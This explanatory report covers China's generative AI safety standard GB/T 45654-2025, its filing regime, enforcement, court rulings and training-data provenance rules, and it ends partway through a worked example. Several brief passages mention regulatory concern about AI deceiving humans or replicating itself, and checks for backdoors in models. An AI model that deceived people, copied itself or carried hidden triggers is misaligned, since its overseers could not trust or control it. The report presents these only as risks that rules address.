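# Safety requirements on AI models in China: training-data records, content filters and limits on text generation

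## The Chinese rules and what they ask of the model

China regulates generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly through rules for the companies that offer it to the public. Most of those rules concern the finished product, but some apply to the underlying model. They cover where the developer got the training data, what the developer filtered out of it, and what the model produces before any outside filter is applied. The most detailed of these model rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a title taken from the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

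### The model and the service around it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the parameters until it predicts the next token well. A token is a word, a character or a fragment of a word. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to make its answers more useful and acceptable.

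When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, an essay on AI companions, gives the example of a chatbot that returns a declaration of love by generating its reply from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

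Most people use a model through a service, such as a website or an app, with accounts, terms of use and staff who deal with complaints. The service usually also has one program that checks the question before the model receives it and another that checks the answer before the user sees it. A provider can add a banned word to these filters in minutes without changing the model. If the developer also publishes the model's parameters for download (open weights), anyone can run it without the filters, and only the restraint that came from training remains.

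Analysts use "model layer" for the training data, the training and the model's raw output, and "service layer" for everything the provider builds around the model. Neither is a legal term, and neither is among the seven terms the standard defines, which include "service provider" and "safety data annotation". The standard places all its requirements, including those about training, on the service provider.

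### From the Interim Measures to the standard

According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, China regulates AI through foundational laws on matters such as cybersecurity and personal information, administrative measures on particular technologies, and technical standards. It has no single AI law. Regulators have addressed the technologies one at a time: recommendation algorithms in March 2022, realistic synthetic media ("deep synthesis") later that year, generative AI in 2023, the labelling of AI-generated content in 2025 and humanlike companions in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Progressive AI regulation*).

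The rules on generative AI are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, issued them with six other bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They run to 24 articles and stay general. Several of them nonetheless bear on the model:

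- Article 7 obliges providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property, to have consent or another legal ground for personal information, and to improve the quality of the data.
- Article 8 requires clear rules and spot checks where people label data by hand.
- Article 14 obliges a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it and also to correct the model through further training.
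- Article 19 obliges providers to explain the sources, types and labelling rules of their training data to inspectors who ask.

Article 17 adds a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

Zhang, a law professor whose name also appears in the standard's list of drafters, reads the Interim Measures as focusing on the service layer and leaving space for technology to develop at the "model level". Zou and Zhang (a different Zhang) also see the Measures as mainly targeting the risks of public-facing services, above all their content. This seems right as a description of emphasis. But a provider that has to retrain a model because of something it wrote has a duty at the model layer, regardless of the regulation's title.

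The Interim Measures set no measurable standard for compliance. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites the clause requiring "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable as an example of how abstract they are. On 29 February 2024, TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, issued numerical criteria in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, better known as TC260-003. This technical document, which ranks one level below a national standard, introduced the list of 31 risks and pass marks for data and for answers. Providers had to assess themselves against it, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report when they filed. An in-house report needed the signatures of three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal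 representative.

The draft national standard of 17 May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), dropped two provisions of TC260-003. One required a provider building on another company's foundation model to choose a model that had gone through filing. Bit Wise recounts that some readers took this for a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3. Under the other, providers were to pay attention to the long-term dangers that AI might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, or that people might use it to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The draft's overview separated developing the model before launch from providing the service afterwards. This is closer to the analysts' two layers than any other text in the series comes, and the final version has no such passage.

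The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard on 25 April 2025, along with two companion standards that have the same effective date as the main one. The companions are *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652) and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674). The main standard refers readers to them for more on training data and on annotation, the labelling of data for training.

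Many of the companies the standard covers helped write it. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, Ant Group, iFlytek, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with universities such as Tsinghua and Fudan and state bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek was not among the drafters of the 2024 document, TC260-003. Zhipu AI, Baichuan and SenseTime were, but they are not on the 2025 list. ByteDance and Tencent are on neither list.

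The main thresholds are the same in 2025 as in TC260-003, so they give no sign that the companies wrote themselves an easier test. However, the pass marks for filtered training data and for refusals moved from the main text to an appendix "for reference", while the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent mark for the model's answers stayed in the main text. The final text goes further than its predecessors on the model itself. It adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), names fine-tuning on safety examples as a way to make answers safer, and sets rules for models that run on the user's own device. But it drops a requirement, present in both 2024 texts, to assess the supply chain of chips and software.

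The Interim Measures, which sit above all these rules, remain in force. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 2 September, presents them and the labelling rules of September 2025 as the framework that regulators are still refining. It cites the CAC as saying that the providers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot have tightened their review of both training content and output. The report gives figures for the items, accounts and websites that the authorities acted against, but none for training data.

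### The three parts of the standard

The standard's requirements are in sections 4, 5 and 6. Section 4 covers training data, defined as all data used directly as input for model training, including data for pre-training and fine-tuning. Providers must sample each source before and after collecting from it, keep evidence of where the data came from, filter all of it before use, respect intellectual property and personal information, and train and test annotators. Annotators may not review items they annotated.

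Section 5 covers the model. During training, providers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must show none of the 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. The rest of the section deals with monitoring for attacks, reassessment after important updates, and separating the computers that train the model from those that run it.

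A short note in section 5 defines model-generated content as content that comes directly from the model, without any other processing. Combined with the 90 percent rule, this means that a provider cannot pass by putting a strict filter in front of an unsafe model, because the model's raw output has to meet the threshold. This is the standard's clearest requirement on the model itself rather than the service built around it.

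Section 6, on safety measures, mostly covers the service: whom it suits, what the provider discloses to users, protections for minors, complaints, checks on user input, backups and on-device models.

The analysts' layers do not match these sections exactly. Monitoring user input belongs to the service layer, but section 5 has a rule about it. Section 6 covers users' right to keep their conversations out of the training data, though this affects what the model learns. The duty to refuse certain questions has also moved. In TC260-003 it was a safety measure of the service, but since the May 2024 draft it has been a requirement on the model's output. The duty hardly changed, but a provider would now naturally look to the model rather than the service to meet it.

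The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title means both safety and security. The drafters chose "security" for the English title of the Chinese edition, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). CSET's translators mostly write "safety" because they consider the document to be mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. Their choice is defensible, but neither English word fits throughout, because *anquan* covers a stolen dataset, a backdoor, a wrong answer about medicine and an incitement to overthrow the state. The standard contains almost nothing about "AI safety" in the sense of keeping powerful systems under human control.

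### The 31 risks

What the standard does mean by an *anquan* risk is set down in its Appendix A, which sorts 31 of them into five groups.

| Group | Number | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.1 Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
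| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property; breach of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| A.4 Violations of the rights of others | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; harm to reputation; harm to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
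| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content without gross errors that still cannot help the user |

The groups follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost point for point. That article starts with the "Core Socialist Values", then covers discrimination, commercial conduct, the rights of others, and accuracy and reliability. It also mentions transparency, which the standard handles in section 6. The standard turns these principles into items that a tester can check, but each of the first four groups ends with a catch-all item for "other" cases, so 27 risks are specific and 4 are open-ended. Even among the 27, "harming the national image" leaves much to the tester's judgment.

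The training-data requirements cover "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content that shows any of the first 29 risks on the list. The test of the model's answers covers all 31. The other two risks, in group A.5, concern services such as medical information, psychological counselling, finance and critical infrastructure, where an inaccurate or useless answer is itself a danger. For an ordinary chatbot, accuracy falls under a separate, softer rule in section 5, which requires technical measures to reduce errors.

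The reference methods in Appendix B give the groups of risks unequal weight. They call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in A.1 and 100 for each in A.2, and set no minimum for any other risk. The bank of questions that a model should refuse also has to cover only those 17 risks. Bit Wise, writing about the May 2024 draft, concluded that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. The weighting points that way and remains in the final text, but some of it may have a more practical cause, because a list of words can catch a slogan or a slur far more easily than a breach of business ethics. CSET's introduction to TC260-003 is more mixed, noting that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised internationally and that others are specific to China's censored internet.

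The list also mixes two sorts of problem. A reviewer can recognise incitement or pornography from the text or image alone, but usually cannot recognise copyright infringement that way. The same paragraph may be lawful training data for a company with a licence and unlawful for one without. A classifier cannot detect this difference from the text, so filters are of little use and the provider needs paperwork showing that it has the right to use the material.

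### Records, results and techniques

A rule can require a provider to keep a record, achieve a result or use a technique. A record is a document such as a licence, a contract or a log. A result is a measurable outcome, and the provider may choose how to reach it. A technique is a particular method that the provider must use, however well it works. The standard mostly requires records and results.

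Records dominate the rules on where data came from. A provider needs collection records for data it gathered itself, a valid contract for data it bought, and users' authorisation for conversations it trains on. (CSET's English has "should" for the last of these, but the Chinese edition uses 应, the verb of obligation, and not 宜, the verb of recommendation.)

The main text sets two thresholds for sampling results. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks.

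The rules mostly give techniques as examples. Providers must filter all training data, but the methods "include but are not limited to" keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories) and manual spot checks. To make the model's answers safer, a provider "may" build a bank of risky test questions or fine-tune on safety examples.

Sections 6.5 and 6.7 are exceptions. Section 6.5 requires providers to screen what users type with keywords, classification models "and other means", so it names some methods but allows others. Section 6.7 goes further for models on phones and other devices, which must come with a security module that uses keyword libraries or similar technology to review what the model generates. It makes sense that this rule is the most specific, because a provider cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's phone.

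Some rules don't fit any of the descriptions neatly. The duty to treat safety as a main measure of quality during training concerns priorities, and under Appendix B the assessor checks it by reviewing technical plans and training records. The 5 percent limit is nominally a requirement about results, but the assessor checks it in a similar way, by drawing at least a tenth of the provider's own sampling records and reading the percentages in them. For the 90 percent rule, by contrast, the assessor puts at least 1,000 questions to the model and examines its answers.

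The strength of the evidence therefore varies by requirement. A genuine contract can cover poor data, and a sampling record is only as reliable as the sampling. Testing answers gives direct evidence about the model, but only for the questions in the bank, and a model can pass with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. A mandatory technique would be easy to verify but might achieve little. The standard prescribes no technique for decoding, the step at which the model's probabilities become words.

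## Whether the requirements bind, and whom

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The "T" in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended". China's Standardization Law requires everyone to follow mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB alone, but only encourages the use of recommended ones. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance vendor, lists four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025, of which only the one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory.

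A provider that does not follow the standard may be unable to launch its product, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures makes filing compulsory for many public services. According to its introduction, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard supports filing and registration, testing and evaluation, and can also serve as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. The standard therefore gets most of its force from the binding duty to file, and a provider that does not have to file has far less reason to follow it.

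### Filing step by step

For generative AI, filing (*bei'an*) works much like a licence, although the term ordinarily means only putting something on record with an authority. In October 2023, the South China Morning Post reported in *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* that the government had "approved" a batch of services the month before, from companies including Baidu, iFlytek, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and SenseTime. These companies got through before TC260 published the first draft of its criteria.

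The procedure now has two tracks, one for services and one for products that call a model already on file. According to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026) and the standard, the route for a service is roughly this:

1. The provider assesses the service against the standard, or hires an evaluator to do so. The assessment covers all three parts of the standard, including the 90 percent mark for raw output.
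2. The provider applies through the local branch of the CAC.
3. The national CAC completes the filing and announces it.
4. The product carries the model's name and its filing number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

For the paperwork, Article 17 refers providers to the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. A filing must include the company's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to publish. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing or reject an incomplete one with reasons. This time limit is for checking documents and may not be long enough for testing a model. The CAC's announcement has no figures on how long filings take.

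The announcement also lists only successful filings. Without the number of applications, nobody outside the CAC can calculate a pass rate or tell whether a weak model is rejected or just delayed while its developer fixes it. A provider that fails gets no filing number, so it has no regular way to offer the service to the public.

The provider or an evaluator it hires produces the test results in the assessment report. Officials can use the same standard for their own checks, but the CAC's announcement does not establish how often they rerun the tests. If they rarely do, filing is mostly a review of what companies report about themselves.

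By 31 October 2026 the CAC had completed filings for 1,245 services, and its local branches had registered another 955 apps and functions that call a filed model. Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Filed as of 30 June* (2026) put the totals four months earlier at 988 and 598. Filings grew 26 percent over those four months and registrations grew 60 percent. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included three that run on phones and one humanlike companion. These totals count services, so they do not show how many different models China has.

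### Who has to comply

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, but the duty to file applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined that phrase in 2018, before generative AI chatbots were common. Their definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to do something specific.

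The standard's scope clause covers service providers carrying out activities related to generative AI services, and does not mention public opinion. The introduction narrows the aim to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers outside that group can use the standard as a guide to good practice, but no filing requirement obliges them to meet it.

**A public chatbot** clearly has to file, even though it fits the 2018 definition awkwardly, since a program that talks with one person at a time is not much like a forum. Regulators have treated chatbots as covered from the start, and companies have filed rather than contest this. Foreign chatbots are not exempt. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC can have other bodies block a service from abroad that breaks the rules. Apple chose to file its "Apple Intelligence" service in China. Yicai reported that in November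 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended the service to tablets and laptops.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank that lets employees draft memos with a model therefore has nothing to file, and neither does a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it. The exemption ends if the bank puts the same tool in its customer app. The Interim Measures do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers cases such as a tool open only to a company's suppliers.

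**A downloadable model with no service attached** falls into a gap in the rules. All the duties fall on service providers, and a developer that only publishes weights is hard to describe as one. Chinese legal experts and industry figures, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, support this reading in an article in *Science*. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, they describe Chinese regulation as focused on service providers, with exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models, and they approve of this because it encourages innovation. They also recommend more caution for the most capable models.

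The gap is smaller in practice than on paper. A company that downloads the weights and launches a public chatbot becomes a provider and has to file. Large Chinese developers also tend to run public services, so the authorities see some version of their models. But the filing is for the service. It does not oblige the developer to publish the version that was assessed, and someone who runs the weights at home does not have to file.

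The rules for **apps built on another firm's model** have changed the most. The first draft, of October 2023, required a filed foundation model. The drafters dropped that requirement in May 2024, and Section 5 of the final text does not include it. Read alone, the standard now lets a developer build on any model, Chinese or foreign.

The filing procedure restores much of the old demand. Only an app that directly calls a filed model can use the lighter track, registration with the local branch of the CAC. An app that could influence opinion and runs on an unfiled model would presumably have to go through the full filing, so its provider would have to assess someone else's training data, often without access to the records. It is easier to choose a model that has already been filed. In September and October 2026, 224 products used the registration track and 133 went through the full filing.

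A developer can change how a filed model behaves with hidden instructions or by fine-tuning a copy, and the provider of the original model has tested neither change. A product that sends hidden instructions with each question probably still qualifies for registration, the lighter track. A product that runs a fine-tuned copy on the developer's own computers probably does not, because this hardly counts as directly calling the filed model.

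### Penalties and enforcement

Article 21 of the Interim Measures leaves punishment mostly to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set time. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. None of these penalties is tied to a particular threshold in the standard.

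Enforcement has become more active, but mostly of other rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. Of the four standards, only the one on labelling is mandatory, and an inspector can check a label by looking at the product. The Xinhua report of September 2026 likewise gives figures for posts, accounts and websites. Such figures show that the authorities punish bad output and missing labels, but not that anyone has lost a filing for exceeding the 5 percent limit on unlawful content in a data source.

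In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for incidents after launch, a stage that filing does not cover. AI Safety in China describes a scale of four severity levels, from general incidents to cases such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are to monitor inputs and outputs, contain a problem by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidelines are again a technical document, not a law.

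The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a clause on AI, Article 20. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, and it commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no binding duties for developers, which seems right, since every commitment in it is the government's.

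CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese developers. As an example of the standard's added detail, it cites procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has permission.

A filing describes a service as it was on one day, and it may not be updated when the model changes. According to the CAC's announcement, more than 1,100 services had completed filing by the end of August 2026, and the CAC recorded a change to only one filing in the following two months. Chinese companies surely updated more than one model in that time. Perhaps providers reassess their models after important updates, as the standard requires, but a new version does not count as a change to the filing. In that case, the reassessment happens inside the company and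 does not appear in the public record.

The volume of work also supports CSET's doubt. The CAC completes more than two filings per calendar day, and the training data for a single large model can run to trillions of tokens, so officials can only check samples. The filing requirement itself does seem to work. Companies file in growing numbers, Apple among them, and a product without a filing number is easy to spot. CSET's doubt is therefore strongest for the rules on training data and much weaker for the duty to file, because a company rushing to compete will find it easier to keep poor records than to run a well-known chatbot without a number.

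### What the courts add

Courts provide a different kind of pressure, because a claimant can sue whether or not a regulator has acted. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued its *Opinions on the Lawful Trial of Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*, whose 24 articles guide lower courts in applying existing laws.

Under Article 3, a court holds someone liable for harm done with AI only if that person was at fault, unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. The Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, presumes fault, so a company accused of mishandling personal data has to prove that it was not at fault. News reports sometimes say that software services are liable only for fault, which is close but leaves out these exceptions. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *Translating the Rules*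 (2026), explains that self-driving cars and similar AI products fall under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. He treats generative AI separately because it mostly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone.

Courts judging fault are to consider the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system was, the potential risks, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. A provider that met the standard's thresholds could use its assessment report as evidence of care, while one that never assessed its model would be in a worse position, even if no regulator had required it to file. So a recommended standard can become persuasive in court, though it is not yet clear how much weight judges will give it.

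Article 7 makes a provider's liability for harm to reputation, privacy and similar personal rights depend on notice. If a model produces a false accusation against someone, that person can notify the provider, with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. A provider that then fails to act in time is liable for the damage. If a user deliberately provoked the content, the user is liable, and so is a provider that ignores the notice. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained the rule in CCTV News's *Who Is Responsible When AI-Generated Content Infringes?* (2026) by saying that providers cannot foresee what every user will type, and that the volume is too great to require them to predict, review and block each infringing answer in advance.

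This is fairly consistent with the regulator's demand that models be tested and user input screened, because the standard does not require a perfect model either. It allows a share of bad answers in a sample, and the court decides who pays when one of them harms a particular person. Case outcomes varied before the Opinion. People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026) mentions two well-known cases about "AI hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. The provider was not liable in the first such case in China, but the provider was liable in another case, where the model had invented criminal charges.

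Copyright cases could give developers more reason to keep training records than the filing does. The claimant has to show that the model produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the claimant's work. According to *The Supreme Court Issues Its First Judicial Rules on AI* (Liu, 2026), a developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model operates. The judge Li Jian's justification was that nobody else can obtain that evidence. A company could therefore lose a lawsuit because it lacks a record that officials never asked to see.

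The court did not decide whether training on copyrighted works without permission is unlawful. *The Supreme Court Clarifies the Rules for AI Intellectual Property Cases* (An, 2026) describes the disagreement, drawing on the court's published commentary. Supporters of free use compare training to human learning and point to the cost of finding and paying a vast number of rights holders. Opponents answer that models sometimes reproduce the works or compete with them, and that the existing exceptions in copyright law do not cover training. Developers have to document their sources without knowing which ones a court will accept.

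Developers of open models get more lenient treatment. Under the Opinion, courts are to consider how much control developers keep over open and closed models. A court may also excuse a developer that supplies "some code modules" needed for AI software, free and as open source, if the developer has publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks. According to An, the court's commentary reasons that such developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over what others do with the code.

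You Yunting, a lawyer writing in Huxiu's *The Supreme Court's New Rule* (2026), checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found disclaimers but no account of functions or risks. He expects the companies to rewrite them. His conclusion may be too strict, since the clause requires a public explanation but doesn't say it must be in the licence, and a description published beside the weights might be enough. The wording "some code modules" is a harder problem, because a complete set of model weights is neither code in the usual sense nor a module, and a court could decide that the phrase doesn't cover it. If a court decides that it does, the clause will give developers of open weights their first real incentive to disclose risks, which the filing rules do not provide.

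### The AI law that does not exist yet

A comprehensive AI law could settle whom the rules cover, but China has none. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that he also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, but it mentions no date. In the spring, the justice minister had promised to speed up research on AI legislation during the year.

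Legal scholars have already written their own drafts, none of which has official status. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a full draft of about 30 pages. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a third, a 13-page draft from Nanjing University in April 2026 that leaves the details to later regulations. Scholars at Zhejiang University followed with a draft in October.

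The Nanjing draft addresses the gap for open weights by giving separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users. Under such a law, a company that publishes a model but runs no service would be a developer, whereas today it can argue that it has no regulated role. The draft also lists high-risk activities, including those with a capacity for social mobilisation, so it would keep the concept behind the filing duty.

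Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe for a systematic AI law and that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. The history of the standard supports the point about rigidity. In 18 months, TC260 and the standardisation authorities went through two drafts, a technical document and a final standard, adding and dropping duties between versions. A national law would be much harder to revise. But relying on a standard means that the most detailed rules on Chinese models remain, formally, recommendations.

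## Records of where training data came from

A provenance record is a document or log showing where an item of training data came from and what gives the developer the right to use it. The Chinese rules on data depend on these records because a finished model's parameter file contains only numbers, with no list of the training data for an inspector to check.

Developers also keep other documents that resemble provenance records. A licence gives permission to use a work, but it doesn't show where the developer's copy came from or whether whoever granted the licence owned the work. A dataset description gives the size, languages and subject matter of a collection. Model cards, which developers publish with their models, give similar information about a model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls them self-declared statements, because developers write them by hand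 and nothing guarantees that they are complete or accurate. A public summary describes a model's training data in broad terms. A provenance record is more specific. For a novel, it might contain the seller's name, the contract, the delivery date and an identifier for the file, so that someone could trace the text back to the sale.

### Sources and items

GB/T 45654-2025 counts a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset as one "data source". A news site with a million articles is therefore one source, and so is a downloadable dataset with text from a million sites. Some of a provider's duties apply once per source, such as signing a contract or sampling for the 5 percent limit on illegal and unhealthy content, while others apply to each item. For example, a medical forum may allow crawling and pass the sampling test, but the provider still needs a legal ground to use a post that gives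 a named patient's diagnosis.

The companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, specifies the metadata, or descriptive labels, that go with each sample. A web page is labelled with its address, an item from another organisation's dataset with the names of the dataset and the organisation, and a conversation with the name of the service and an identifier for the user. Providers must also keep training batches separate and label them, so that they can trace what went into each batch.

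The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required providers to add metadata to all samples. The final text only regulates what the metadata must contain when a provider adds it. This may change little in practice, because the assessor draws at least 1,000 samples for each type of source and expects to find the metadata on all of them.

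Both standards require several sources for each language and each type of data. GB/T 45652 adds that each source must make up at least 1 percent of its type. The drafters probably meant each kind of source, such as websites, other organisations or users, which is how the assessment method words it. If every domain name counted as a source, a web crawl could not meet the requirement, because at most 100 sources can each make up 1 percent of the data.

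A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard gives a figure for "reasonable". The assessor looks for the mix within a single training batch, so the provider has to know where the data in each batch came from.

### Four kinds of data

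Section 4.1.3 of the main standard sorts training data by how the provider obtained it.

Open-source data has the lightest rule. The provider must comply with the dataset's licence or obtain separate authorisation. Some licences allow any use that credits the compiler, but others forbid commercial use, so a company that sells access to its chatbot has to check whether each licence permits this.

Self-collected data includes what a provider gathers from the internet and what it produces itself. The provider must have collection records and may not collect anything that others have expressly placed off limits. The standard's examples are personal information that someone has refused to share and web pages closed to crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically. A website's operator can close pages through robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of the site that crawlers should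 avoid, or through other technical barriers. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but the standard makes respecting it a condition of using the data. If the operator has set up neither robots.txt nor another barrier, the pages don't count as closed to crawlers.

For commercial data, the provider must have a valid contract and obtain the seller's commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting materials. The provider must review these commitments and materials along with the data, and may not use the data if the seller cannot supply them.

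Providers that train on user input must keep a record that the user authorised its use. Section 6.3 adds that they must give users a convenient way to turn the collection off, within four clicks of the main screen if it is a menu option, and tell them about it prominently. The off switch suggests that collection is on by default, which fits awkwardly with requiring a record that the user agreed to it. Most providers will probably log when a user accepted the terms of service and treat that as the authorisation, but the standard doesn't specify whether that is enough.

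Appendix B gives the assessor these checks:

| Kind of data | Minimum sample | What every sampled entry must have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source | 10% of the datasets | Compliance with the licence, or an authorisation document |
| Self-collected | 1,000 items | A collection record, with details such as a timestamp and the source |
| Self-collected, second check | 100 of those 1,000 items | No content that others had forbidden anyone to collect |
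| Commercial | 10% of the purchase records | Contract, the seller's commitments and proof, and a record of the provider's review |
| User input | 10% of the data or 1,000 items | A record of the user's authorisation |

A single failure in any row makes the result non-compliant, so the strictness of each check depends on its sample size. If a share *p* of the items is defective, a random sample of *n* items contains no defective ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of a crawl has no collection record, the sample of 1,000 will miss this about 4 times in 100,000. If 1 percent of the crawl came from pages closed to crawlers, the sample of 100 will miss that 37 percent of the time. The check for missing records is therefore far more sensitive than the check for closed pages, although collecting closed pages does more harm to the people who own the content.

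The check on forbidden content has another weakness. Website operators change their robots.txt files, so an assessor has to know what the file contained on the day of the crawl, which a timestamp and a web address don't show. A careful developer would save a copy of the file with each crawl, but neither standard requires it.

Sampling a tenth of the datasets is an even weaker check when a provider has few of them. If one dataset out of 30 has no valid licence, an assessor who picks three at random will miss it nine times out of ten.

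### Personal information and intellectual property

The consent rules apply to all four kinds of data. In CSET's English translation, providers must obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances set by law, which would make consent necessary every time. But under the standard's own assessment method and the Chinese text of GB/T 45652, either consent or another legal ground is enough. The difference is large for web data, because providers can't ask everyone whose name appears on a website for consent. One other legal ground, in the Personal Information Protection Law, is reasonable use of information that people have made public themselves. For sensitive personal information, such as medical details or financial accounts, the standard requires either separate consent from each person or another legal ground.

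The assessor first examines a sample of the data that the provider has declared to be personal, drawing at least 1,000 items or 10 percent. The assessor then searches at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information the provider missed, and repeats the search for sensitive information. If one item in 1,000 contains personal information without a legal ground, the provider has a 2 percent chance of passing the search. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance rises to 67 percent. At that lower rate, a collection of ten billion items would contain a million such items.

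GB/T 45652 also requires a deletion policy that lets people have their information removed from the data within a set time. The rule covers only the data, and deleting information from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

The main standard's rules on intellectual property mostly concern how the company is organised. The provider needs a policy, a person in charge of it, a channel for complaints and a clause in the user agreement about the risks of using generated content. The provider must also not infringe the lawful rights of others, but the standard does not define when training does so, and the Supreme People's Court has not resolved the question. The assessor interviews the person in charge to check that they understand the subject and enters test questions into the service to see how it handles infringement, but neither step involves examining books in the training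 data.

GB/T 45652 goes further: a provider that discovers an infringement before training may not use the data, and the assessor draws at least 1,000 processed items to check whether the provider identified the main infringement risks and dealt with them. The rule does not specify what should happen to a model if the provider discovers an infringement after training.

### One company's file

Suppose that a company trains a chatbot on a crawl of Chinese websites, an open dataset of English encyclopaedia articles, 40,000 books bought from a distributor and a year of conversations with its own users. To satisfy both standards, its file would need roughly the following:

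- **The crawl:** the address of every page, the time of collection, and some evidence that the crawler obeyed robots.txt and other restrictions.
- **The encyclopaedia:** the name of the dataset and the organisation behind it, the licence, and any source information that already came with the articles, which the company has to preserve.
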